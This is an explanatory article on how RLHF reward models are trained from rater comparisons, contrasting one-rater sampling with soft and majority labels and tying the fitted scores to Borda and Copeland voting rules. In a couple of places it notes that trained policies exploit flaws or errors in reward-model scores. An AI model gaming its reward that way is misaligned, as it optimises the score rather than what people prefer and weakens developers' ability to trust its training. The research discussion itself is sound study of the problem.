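# Sampling One Rater or Pooling Many in Preference Learning

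## How people's choices train a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for adjusting an AI system so that it gives answers people prefer. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, which makes it good at continuing a passage but not reliably good at doing what someone asks. So developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and use their choices to adjust the model. The people who choose are called raters (or annotators or labelers), and a prompt with two candidate answers is called a comparison.

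Raters often disagree about the same comparison. A developer can give each comparison to one rater and train the reward model on that person's choice, or give it to several raters and combine their choices.

### From the rater's screen to the model

The AI company Anthropic described its rating screen in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The rater asks a model for help with any text-based task in a chat window and receives two responses. The rater picks one and the conversation continues from there, so a single conversation yields about four comparisons. The rater also marks how strong the preference is, but Anthropic used this only to discard the weakest preferences. It gave the remaining comparisons equal weight, so each one records only which response the rater preferred.

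The developer then fits a reward model to many such bits. This is usually a language model altered to output a number instead of text. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, r. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a rater prefers answer x to answer y:

$$P(x \succ y) = \sigma(r(x) - r(y)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))}}$$

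Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, write the same formula as exp(r(x)) divided by exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y)). Equal scores give a probability of one half. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change any prediction.

To fit the scores, the developer minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual verdict:

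$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$$

Suppose the reward model scores answer x at 1.2 and answer y at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that a rater will pick x 69% of the time. If the rater picks x, the loss is −ln(0.69), or 0.37. If the rater picks y, the loss is −ln(0.31), or 1.17. Training then shifts the scores to reduce the loss, and shifts them more if the rater picked y. Now suppose ten raters judge this pair and seven choose x. The total loss is lowest when the predicted probability is 0.7, which requires a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap between two scores therefore estimates the log odds that a rater will prefer one answer to the other.

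In practice, a reward model cannot learn each gap separately, because each rater sees a tiny fraction of the answers and few raters see any given answer. It has to generalise from similar comparisons. Dai and Fleisig split the task into generalising to answers nobody has judged and deciding how to aggregate the preferences of people who disagree. They argue that RLHF researchers have worked almost entirely on generalising.

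In the last step, the developer trains the policy, the AI system itself, to produce answers that score well. OpenAI described a widely copied version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its paper on the InstructGPT models. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the score to keep the policy close to the starting model. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to write an answer, the penalty is ln(10), about 2.3, multiplied by a constant that the developer sets. The penalty limits how far the policy can exploit flaws in the reward model. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization, but they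 need the same labels.

This procedure includes no check for whether the raters agree. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that the standard methods assume one true reward function, which human choices reflect with some noise. If the raters want different things, fitting one reward model to all their choices aggregates their preferences, whether or not the developer intended it.

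### Why raters disagree

A rater may click the wrong button by mistake or overlook a false statement in an answer. Ambiguous instructions can lead one rater to take "better" to mean safer and another to take it to mean more useful. Even raters who understand the task in the same way and read both answers carefully may have different values or tastes. The cross-entropy loss treats every verdict for y the same way, whatever produced it.

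*Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task or the annotator, and separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model could in principle learn. Xu, Santosh and Plank argue in *Position* (2025) that better training and clearer guidelines can reduce errors, but that genuine differences of perspective cannot and should not be eliminated.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied how often raters disagree and why, using two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even after the researchers set aside cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. The researchers read samples of the diverging cases by hand and noted the causes, sometimes more than one per case. Answer length played a part in 38% of the sampled MultiPref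 cases and 44% of the sampled HelpSteer2 cases. Prompts that allowed more than one reading played a part in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%.

So mistakes seem to account for a minority of the disagreement, though these percentages are rough. The samples were small, and the three researchers who sorted the cases agreed with one another only moderately. A lot of the remaining disagreement is about taste in length and layout rather than moral questions.

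Ambiguity and differences in values are harder to distinguish in practice than in definition. *Safe RLHF* (2023) found that raters agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% and 66.53% of the time when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. (Two people choosing at random between two options would agree 50% of the time.) The overall question may have been vague, but it also required each rater to decide how much risk to accept for more helpfulness, and people may differ on that for good reasons. When the question is split, the developer has to make that decision later in training.

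### What a rater is for

Whether disagreement among raters is a defect depends on why the developer asked them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles for raters.

In the role Coyne calls extension, raters stand in for the designers, who lack the time to judge every case. The right verdict is the one the designers would have given, so disagreement among raters is noise. A yes-or-no label is usually enough, and the designers may overrule any rater they think is wrong.

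Raters' judgments can also serve as evidence, and how to use them depends on the question. If the question is whether a medication dose is correct, combining their judgments helps to find the answer. Three independent raters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority about 78% of the time. If the question is whether a community finds a phrase offensive, the developer wants to know how opinion is divided. A label that records only the majority view would leave out a 60-40 split.

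In the third role, authority, raters are entitled to decide because of whom they represent, as a legislature is. Coyne thinks this requires a random or representative group, and finds it implausible that a single rater has this authority. How to resolve disagreement among raters becomes a question of fairness. Majority rule is one option, but Coyne thinks the choice of rule must be justified on moral rather than statistical grounds.

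Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and screened raters partly on agreement with their judgments. Anthropic's 2022 work is classified as evidence, because the company let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves and hoped for some wisdom of the crowd. Neither project fits its role perfectly. OpenAI told raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without specifying whose standard to use, and Coyne suspects that instructions like this partly explain the low agreement found across the field. Coyne proposes separating the questions and treating each according to its role. The same developer might then take a majority on drug doses and preserve the split on offensiveness.

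### How many raters see each comparison

OpenAI used about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, but usually had just one judge each comparison, "for cost reasons". Each contractor ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, which produced 6 to 36 comparisons that all reflected one person's judgment. Where OpenAI could check, its contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI acknowledged that having several contractors label the same examples would help show where they disagree.

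Anthropic also collected one label per comparison, which was natural because each comparison arose in the rater's own conversation. Its researchers and raters agreed only about 63% of the time. Although both companies used one label per comparison, neither drew its raters at random from the people who would use the model. OpenAI screened its contractors, and at one stage roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of Anthropic's data.

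The chipmaker NVIDIA used one rater per response in its first HelpSteer dataset, but *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) required at least three because early tests suggested that agreement between raters was crucial for training. These raters scored each answer on a five-point scale instead of choosing between two answers. When their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people scored the answer, and the team kept the three scores closest together. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 on weighted kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Clearer guidelines probably account for part of the rise. But the team also removed raters who often disagreed with others, and in all it discarded about half of the individual annotations, so the rise doesn't reliably measure how far people's judgments converged.

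Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, applied a similar filter to direct comparisons. Three to five raters scored each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Zero was not an option. The team kept the three closest scores and dropped the comparison if those differed by more than two points. Otherwise, they averaged the three scores and rounded the result. In an example from NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* dataset page, scores of −1, −3 and −2 become −2.

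No comparison on which the three remaining raters disagreed about the better answer reached the reward models. When they disagree, their scores can only be a mix of −1 and 1, since any other mix of signs is more than two points apart. The average is then a third of a point either way, which rounds to 0, and the team did not train on zeros. The dataset's very high kappa of 0.890 was measured after most of this filtering. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.268 on MultiPref, and 0.389 on HelpSteer2 after restoring the high-disagreement comparisons that NVIDIA had excluded.

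Meta built its Community Alignment dataset to study disagreement instead of removing it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in five countries, with at least ten raters on each of 2,582 prompts. Answers sampled independently from a model tend to express similar values, so raters have little to disagree about, and no method of combining their choices can recover preferences they had no chance to express. The team therefore asked a model to write several answers at once that represented diverse values.

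| Dataset | Raters per comparison | Individual verdicts public? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | 1 | Yes, but not linked to raters |
| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5, at most 3 kept | Yes, in a later release |
| MultiPref | 4 | Yes, in a later release |
| HelpSteer3 | 3 to 5, at most 3 kept | Up to 3 per comparison |
| Community Alignment | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Yes |

Much less is known about what the leading AI companies do today. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis which found that, after 2022, developers of major models virtually stopped reporting who their raters were or how they trained them. Language models, which can rank answers far more cheaply than people, now do some of the judging. Still, Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were hiring human specialists for this work.

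A developer with a budget for 30,000 human verdicts could collect one verdict from a randomly chosen rater on each of 30,000 comparisons, or collect three verdicts on each of 10,000 comparisons and combine them into a vote share or just the majority choice.

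## What is sampled and what is pooled

Training on "one random rater" may mean using one rater per comparison, one for the whole training run, or one for each answer the finished model gives. "Pooling" may mean keeping the vote share (the fraction of raters who prefer one answer) or only the majority's choice. Coyne notes that developers handle disagreement in very different ways and often give only partial reasons.

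### Five procedures

Take a comparison in which 70% of the rater population prefers answer x to answer y.

Under one-label sampling, the developer picks one rater at random for the comparison and trains on that person's choice. The label is x with probability 0.7 and y with probability 0.3. Another randomly picked rater judges the next comparison, so the dataset mixes many people's choices.

For a soft label, several raters judge the comparison and the developer averages their verdicts. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) counts each verdict for x as 1 and each verdict for y as 0, so seven votes out of ten for x give a label of 0.7. The majority label for the same ten votes is x. A developer can turn a soft label into a majority label by checking whether it is above one half, but cannot recover the vote share from a majority label.

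The developer could also draw one rater for a whole training run. That person judges every comparison, so the finished model reflects their preferences.

Finally, the developer could sample a rater each time the finished model answers. This requires knowing what each person wants, so the labels must record which rater gave them. The simplest version fits a separate model to each person and picks one of those models at random for each question.

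| Procedure | When the draw or the pooling happens | Result when 70% prefer x | Random dictatorship? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-label sampling | Labelling | Label is x with probability 0.7 | No |
| Soft labels | Labelling | Label is about 0.7 | No |
| Majority labels | Labelling | Label is usually x | No |
| One rater per training run | Before training | Model always favours x, with probability 0.7 | Yes |
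| One rater per answer | Every answer | About 70% of answers are x | Yes |

A random dictatorship draws one person at random and adopts that person's favourite outcome. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to AI systems. The rule draws a person, with probabilities fixed in advance, and the system behaves as that person would most like. Using one rater for a training run fits this definition if the model captures that rater's preferences. Drawing a new rater for each answer gives each person the same expected benefit as a single draw, as Wojtowicz and colleagues show, but the risks are different. With a single draw, there is a 30% chance that every user gets y for as long as the model is in service.

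One-label sampling differs from a random dictatorship because no single person decides the system's answer. Each label comes from one person, but the reward model's scores depend on labels from many people. If the system always gives the higher-scoring answer, it will pick x every time, while a random dictatorship would pick y 30% of the time.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, ordinary training on anonymous labels can have the same expected effect on people as a random dictatorship. The system must choose between answers with the probabilities that the reward model predicts. Raters must always pick the answer they like better, and each rater's share of the labelling must stay the same across questions. The questions in training must match those in use, and each person's preferences must be a weighted sum of fixed features of the answers. The result depends only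 on vote shares, so it covers soft labels as well as one-label sampling. A developer therefore cannot claim a random dictatorship's resistance to manipulation merely because one random person supplied each label. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats labelling and the finished system's behaviour as separate points at which people's preferences can enter.

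### The same target in expectation

One-label sampling and soft labels look very different in a dataset, but on average they train a reward model towards the same scores. Let p be the vote share for x, and let q = σ(r(x) − r(y)) be the probability that the reward model gives to x. Let z be the label, which is 1 for x and 0 for y. The cross-entropy loss then covers both verdicts in one formula:

$$\ell(z, q) = -z \ln q - (1 - z)\ln(1 - q)$$

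A soft label goes into the same formula as a fraction. Since z appears only as a multiplier, averaging the loss over randomly drawn raters just replaces z with its average, p:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(z, q)] = -p \ln q - (1 - p)\ln(1 - q) = \ell(p, q)$$

The right-hand side is the loss for a soft label of p. The gradient is the slope that determines how far a training step moves the gap between the two scores. For a single verdict it is q − z, which averages to q − p, the gradient for the soft label. Both procedures therefore push the gap towards ln(p/(1 − p)), where q = p.

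Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, prove this for any labels that average to the vote share, including soft labels from three raters, which can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The result also holds for direct preference optimization, which uses the same kind of loss.

The argument holds only if raters are drawn at random from the population of interest. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes this as an assumption that many developers of reward models make without noticing. If a company uses 40 contractors, p is the vote share among those 40, weighted by how many labels each one provides.

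A majority label breaks the equality because its average is the probability that most of the panel prefers x, which is not p. In the 70/30 comparison, a panel of three has a majority for x with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, so training pushes q towards 0.784 instead of 0.7.

| Label | Average label | Target gap between scores |
|---|---|---|
| One random rater | 0.700 | ln(7/3), about 0.85 |
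| Soft label, any number of raters | 0.700 | about 0.85 |
| Majority of three | 0.784 | about 1.29 |
| Majority of five | 0.837 | about 1.64 |
| Majority of a very large panel | 1.000 | infinite |

No finite gap gives a probability of exactly 1, so with a very large panel the gap keeps growing until training stops or something else limits it.

A small panel loses only part of the information about vote shares. Majorities of three increase the target gap by about half, both here and in a 55/45 comparison, where it grows from 0.20 to 0.30. The closer split still gets the smaller gap, because a random panel of three fairly often has a majority for the less popular answer. This happens less often with larger panels, and with a large enough panel, a 55/45 split and a 95/5 split produce the same label.

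### What the extra randomness does

A shared average doesn't make individual training steps equally reliable. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, work out the difference. Write p and q as lists of probabilities, one for each option, and let e be the list with a 1 for the drawn label and 0 elsewhere. The average squared size of the gradient is then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert q - e \rVert^2 = \lVert q - p \rVert^2 + 1 - \lVert p \rVert^2$$

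The expected squared gradient from a single sampled label equals the squared gradient from an exact soft label plus 1 − ‖p‖², where p is the vector of label probabilities. The added term is the variance from drawing only one label. It is zero when all raters agree and 1 − (0.49 + 0.09), or 0.42, when they split 70/30. If the model starts at 50/50 on that comparison, the soft label gives a squared gradient of 0.08 and a single label gives 0.50, so most of the squared gradient in any one step is noise. The noise cancels over many steps, but this requires more labels.

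Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested the equality on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten categories. About 50 people classified each image. The researchers trained an image classifier from scratch on 80% of the images for 200 epochs (passes through the data) and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. One version trained on the full distribution of human labels, another on one human label drawn per image at the start of each epoch, and a third on the majority label. They mainly measured the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the human labels for the held-out images, where lower is better.

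Soft labels gave a loss of 0.5096 and sampled labels gave 0.5052, a difference well within chance. Majority labels gave 0.7284. Accuracy was 86.9% with soft labels, 87.0% with sampled labels and 85.7% with majority labels. The majority-trained model was therefore nearly as good at naming the most popular category, but its probabilities were much further from how people's answers were split.

The sampled labels did this well only because the researchers kept redrawing them. In a separate test, redrawing the labels every epoch gave a loss of 0.5027. Keeping each label for 5 epochs raised the loss to 0.5458, 10 epochs raised it to 0.6054, and 50 epochs raised it to 0.6689. Even at 50 epochs, each image got four draws during training. A preference dataset with one rater per comparison has only one draw for each comparison.

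*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how a model can become overconfident when it learns from a single verdict. Suppose raters pick the better of two answers 73% of the time and the dataset has one verdict on that pair. If nothing else constrains the scores, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two answers' scores is infinite, which makes the model certain of the recorded verdict. There is a 27% chance that this verdict favours the worse answer.

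How much this matters depends on how often the developer reuses the data. During a first pass, every step uses a new comparison with a new random verdict, so the equality in expectation holds throughout. On later passes the model sees the same verdicts again and can start to memorise them instead of learning the vote shares. Zhu and colleagues note that reward models tend to get worse on held-out data after one epoch. The resampling test is therefore a strong reason to avoid many passes over one-rater data, but it probably overstates the damage from a single pass.

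### Evidence from preference data

The photograph experiment shows that the equality can hold when a real neural network is trained, and that majority labels can hide disagreement without much loss of accuracy. It can't show how large either effect is in a reward model. An image classifier can output any set of probabilities for each image, but a reward model has to give each answer one score and predict every comparison from the difference between two scores, so it may be unable to match all the vote shares at once. People also disagree about a blurry photograph for different reasons than they disagree about the tone of an answer. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh caution that they used one dataset and one main architecture.

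Majority labels give similar results in text classification. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compared them with soft labels on politeness ratings, judgments of whether one sentence follows from another, and the harder CIFAR-10H images. On all three, soft labels brought predictions closer to the human distribution without significantly reducing accuracy. The paper reports an average improvement of 32%, but its results by dataset work out at 16%, 13% and 32%, which average about 20%.

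Liu and colleagues test this more directly on about 77,000 pairs of AI answers. They had no vote shares for these pairs, so they simulated them with a strong existing reward model, then trained small reward models for two epochs on either the exact share or one random label drawn from it. On held-out pairs from the same source, a Llama model reached 93.8% accuracy with exact shares and 93.3% with single labels. On RewardBench, a standard test built from other data, the gap was wider, at 81.9% against 76.7%. A Gemma model showed a similar difference. Allowing labels of 0, 0.5 and 1 closed between two thirds and three quarters of the gap.

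That gap of about five points comes from a difference in precision, since both kinds of label have the same target. It is a high estimate of the benefit of soft labels, because the experiment used exact vote shares, which a developer could get only from an unlimited number of raters. The simulated raters differed only by random noise around one set of scores, so the experiment can't show how well a reward model works when people want different things.

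Comparisons of soft and majority labels from several raters give less consistent results. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on four datasets with split votes. Soft labels produced smaller gaps between scores, as the arithmetic predicts, but neither kind of label was always more accurate. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref, accuracy on RewardBench was 75.9% with majority labels and 71.7% with soft labels, while on PPE-P it was 57.1% with majority labels and 59.3% with soft labels. RewardBench treats one answer in each pair as correct, so it gives no credit for recognising a close split. Majority labels also tended to make the predicted probabilities less reliable. On PPE-P, their mean squared error was 0.295, against 0.236 with soft labels. When Fang and colleagues used the MultiPref reward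 models to train a policy, the policy trained with the majority-label model soon learned to exploit errors in the scores.

Zhang and colleagues compared reward models trained on majority labels with models trained on every rater's verdict as a separate example, which on average has the same effect as a soft label. On MultiPref comparisons where raters agreed, training on every verdict lowered the average predicted probability for the model's preferred answer from 0.79 to 0.67. But it didn't make the models better at telling these comparisons from ones where raters strongly disagreed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, they scored 0.438 on MultiPref and 0.489 on HelpSteer2, about the same as with majority labels. The models had become less confident on both kinds of comparison, so putting vote shares in the labels doesn't guarantee that a reward model will learn which comparisons are divisive.

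None of these experiments compares all three kinds of label on human preference data, so the size of the differences in practice remains uncertain, although the difference in targets is clear. The sharpest difference is between procedures that keep vote shares, at least on average, and procedures that discard them. The number of raters doesn't determine which kind a developer is using. In the 70/30 comparison, a developer who pays five raters and keeps only the majority vote trains towards a gap of 1.64, almost twice the 0.85 that matches the population. A developer who pays one random rater gets a much noisier label but trains towards 0.85.

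## From fitted rewards to the model's answers

When raters split 70/30 between two answers, one-label sampling and soft labels both train the reward model towards a reward gap of about 0.85 between them. How often the finished model gives each answer also depends on how the developer trains the policy. If the developer trains it only to raise its score, the policy will give the more popular answer every time. If a penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, it will give a mixture of the two, and the size of the penalty affects how often it gives the more popular one.

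### Two possible answers

Write the penalty for answer x as b ln(π(x)/π₀(x)), where π(x) and π₀(x) are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give x, and b is the penalty weight. At the best policy, score minus penalty is the same for every answer. If it were higher for one answer, the developer could do better by making that answer more likely. Solving for π(x) gives

$$\pi(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/b}}{Z}$$

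where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use this standard result to compare a policy's answers with the raters' preferences. Suppose the starting model gives x and y equally often, and the reward model has learned the vote share p exactly, so the gap between the scores is ln(p/(1 − p)). Then

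$$\pi(x) = \frac{p^{1/b}}{p^{1/b} + (1-p)^{1/b}}$$

| Vote share for x | b = 1 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.1 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 100% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% | 100% |

The policy's answers match the vote shares only at b = 1. At b = 0.1, any answer with a vote share above 70% appears more than 99% of the time, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. The reward model in this calculation is perfect, so better labels wouldn't help.

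Majority labels can have the same effect as a smaller penalty weight, and a larger one can offset them. In the 70/30 comparison, majorities of three train the reward model towards a gap of 1.29, and at b = 1 the policy then gives x 78% of the time. Soft labels with a penalty weight of about 0.66 would lead to the same policy. For fairly close splits, a penalty weight of about 1.5 roughly undoes the exaggeration from majorities of three. Xiao and colleagues similarly point out that b can correct the scale of the scores when a reward model has overfitted its data.

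The formula also assumes that the starting model gives both answers equally often, which is unrealistic. If the starting model gives x only 20% of the time, then at b = 1 the trained policy gives x 37% of the time, even though 70% of raters prefer it. Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of responses with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small open language models, and found that one response was often far more probable than the other. They suspect that length is the cause, because the probability of a text shrinks with every word. But they compared exact wordings, and a model can make the same point in many ways, so the imbalance between kinds of answer may be much smaller than the imbalance between two particular texts.

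Xiao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a bonus of −ln π(x), which encourages variety, so that the policy would match the vote shares whatever the starting model. The best policy then gives each answer with probability proportional to e^r(x). The plain version sometimes produced gibberish, including one word repeated many times, so they kept the bonus only for responses that the starting model was reasonably likely to give and used a penalty for the rest. The mismatch between the policy and the reward model, measured as a divergence that is zero for a perfect match, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT, so more than half of it remained in both cases.

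### Five raters and three answers

With three or more answers, majority labels can change which answer scores highest, which a smaller penalty weight can't do. Suppose five raters rank three answers to one prompt. Three raters rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, and B beats C by five votes to none. A random dictatorship gives A 60% of the time and B 40%.

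Suppose the developer trains a reward model on the vote shares and uses each pair equally often. Only differences between scores matter, so A's score can be set to 0. The loss is then lowest when B scores about 0.31 and C about −1.24. B gets the highest score even though most raters prefer A to B. The unanimous votes for B over C push those two scores apart. C can't fall far below A, because two of the five raters prefer C to A, so part of the gap comes from raising B above A. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

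If all five raters judge every pair and the developer keeps only the majority labels, A wins both of its comparisons and gets the highest score.

| Procedure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Majority labels, highest score | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Vote shares, highest score | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Vote shares, sampled at b = 1 | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| Vote shares, sampled at b = 0.5 | 34% | 63% | 3% |

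The sampled rows assume a starting model that gives all three answers equally often. On that assumption, no penalty weight can make A more common than B, because B has the higher score. At b = 1 the policy also gives C 11% of the time, although a randomly chosen rater would never pick C, because every rater thinks B is better.

One-label sampling has the same problem because it trains the reward model towards the same scores as training on vote shares does. With enough labels, it therefore leads to the same policies. The final model doesn't answer like a random rater, even though the developer drew raters at random throughout training.

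Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that, at b = 1, sampling can match every vote share only if a single set of scores can reproduce them all. No single set can do this for the five raters. A would have to be 1.5 times as likely as each of B and C, which would make B and C equally likely, but the unanimous vote requires that C never appear.

### Why the scores follow Borda

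The fitted scores rank the options by Borda score, which is an option's average share of wins in pairwise comparisons against the other options. Here B scores 0.7 (the average of 0.4 and 1.0), A scores 0.6 and C scores 0.2. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained on pooled choices always ranks options this way if data is unlimited, pairs are drawn uniformly at random and the model can give each option any score.

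The proof rests on what happens when the loss reaches its minimum. For one comparison, the gradient is the predicted vote share minus the actual one. At the minimum, these differences must cancel for each option a:

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma(r(a) - r(c)) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a, c)$$

Here p(a, c) is the share of raters who prefer a to c. For B, the predicted shares (0.576 against A and 0.824 against C) and the actual shares (0.4 and 1.0) both add up to 1.4. So the reward model can get every vote share wrong and still get each option's total right. An option with a higher score has a higher predicted total, and therefore a higher Borda score.

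Siththaranjan and colleagues checked this in a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number, while those from 0.8 upwards were worth either double their number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip. Option 0.9 is worth 0.9 on average, but it loses to almost everything half the time, so its Borda score is only about 0.5. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda scores, not the average values. An and Du (2026) note in their review, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, that training implements this voting rule even when designers mean to stay neutral about how to aggregate preferences.

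With majority labels, every vote share in the equation becomes 0 or 1, so the scores rank options by how many others they beat in a majority vote. Social choice theorists call this the Copeland rule. An option that beats every other option by majority, as A does here, always gets the top score under Copeland but may not under Borda.

This result holds only if the labels record the true majority, which small panels may miss. Suppose a large population has the same 60/40 split as the five raters, and the developer draws a new panel for each comparison. A overtakes B only if it wins more than two thirds of the majority labels in each of its comparisons. Panels of three would give A 64.8% of those labels, so B would still score highest. Panels of five would give A 68.3%, which would put A on top and could change the model's answer.

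Xiao and colleagues (2025) also offer an explanation for why RLHF works well despite its link to Borda. Companies usually collect one label per comparison, so if each pair of answers appears only once, every recorded vote share is 0 or 1. An answer that wins all its recorded comparisons then gets the highest score, but the winner in the data may not be the winner in the population. If a different random rater judges each of the three pairs in the example, A wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time and B wins both of its own 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) and all three scores are equal.

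The result changes if one random rater judges all three pairs, as OpenAI's contractors did when they ranked several answers to a prompt. A reward model fitted to that prompt alone would put A on top 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, as a random dictatorship would. But a useful reward model generalises from many prompts that different people judged. The more it generalises, the more it averages their preferences instead of reproducing any one rater's ranking.

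### Which pairs the developer compares

An answer's Borda score depends on which other answers it is compared with. No rater would choose C in the five-rater example, but removing it changes the result, because A then beats B by 60% to 40% and gets the higher score.

The scores also depend on how often each pair is compared. Suppose the developer keeps C but collects more comparisons between A and B than between the other pairs, while the raters' preferences and the vote shares stay the same. If A and B are compared exactly twice as often as each other pair, they receive equal scores. If they are compared more often than that, A scores higher than B.

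*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) gives an example in which the best option depends on which pair the dataset leaves out. Three groups of raters rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. If the groups are equal in size, two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A dataset with no comparisons between A and C makes A the best option. Leaving out the comparisons between A and B instead makes B the best option, and leaving out those between B and C makes C the best option.

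In practice, comparisons usually involve answers that a language model has generated, so answers that the model gives often appear in more comparisons. A fitted score then reflects how well an answer does against that model's typical output, and could change if the developer collected comparisons from a different model. (Borda also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences.)

### Matching a random rater on average

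Wojtowicz and colleagues found that ordinary training on anonymous labels can have the same expected effect on people as a random dictatorship. Their result doesn't contradict the points above, because they compare total effects over many questions, each with two possible answers.

Recall that they treat a person's utility as a weighted sum of an answer's features. For a question z, let α_z be the difference between the features of the two answers. A model with parameters θ gives the first answer with probability σ(α_z · θ). Wojtowicz and colleagues define the model's impact as

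$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\alpha_z\left(\sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \theta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

The model's impact is how much more of each feature it delivers, on average, than a coin flip between the two answers would. A person's gain from the model is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by the weight that person gives to the feature. Two models with the same impact are therefore equally good for everyone, even if they answer individual questions differently.

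Proposition 4 in their paper shows that a model trained on pooled labels has the same impact as a system that picks a random labeler for each question and gives that person's choice. The five-rater example fits the framework if each answer counts as its own feature and users' questions offer each pair equally often:

| Question | Random rater | Trained model, sampled |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A 60%, B 40% | A 42%, B 58% |
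| A or C | A 60%, C 40% | A 78%, C 22% |
| B or C | B 100%, C 0% | B 82%, C 18% |
| All questions together | A 40%, B 47%, C 13% | A 40%, B 47%, C 13% |

The two systems behave differently on every question, but overall one gives each answer as often as the other does. A person who values A at 10, B at 5 and C at 0 would get 5 points per question on average from a coin flip and about 6.3 from either system. The totals agree because, at the lowest loss, the errors in the predicted vote shares cancel for each feature, which is also why the scores follow Borda.

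Proposition 4 applies even if raters sometimes make mistakes, in which case the random labeler makes them too. If raters make no mistakes and each person's share of the labels is the same for every question, the random labeler is a random dictator.

Theorem 3 in the same paper starts from known individual preferences instead of pooled labels. A person's ideal impact is the impact of a system that always picks the answer they prefer. A random dictatorship's expected impact is the average of these ideals, weighted by each person's chance of being drawn. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single fixed model can usually produce this same impact, so a developer could specify the lottery without ever drawing a person, because the model's own randomness replaces the draw. In the five-rater example, the scores of 0.31, 0 and −1.24 already define such a model.

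There is an exception when the target lies at the edge of what any model can achieve. For instance, if everyone agrees on every question, the model can get arbitrarily close to always giving the preferred answer but can't get all the way there.

The developer can choose any weights for this lottery, such as equal weights for everyone, whereas pooled training weights people by how many labels they provide. But the developer must know each person's preferences to use Theorem 3, and anonymous labels don't reveal them.

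Both results depend on assumptions that the example makes easy to test:

- **Sampling.** If the model always gives the higher-scoring answer, users get B two thirds of the time, A one third of the time and never C. A penalty weight other than 1 or an uneven starting model can also break the match.
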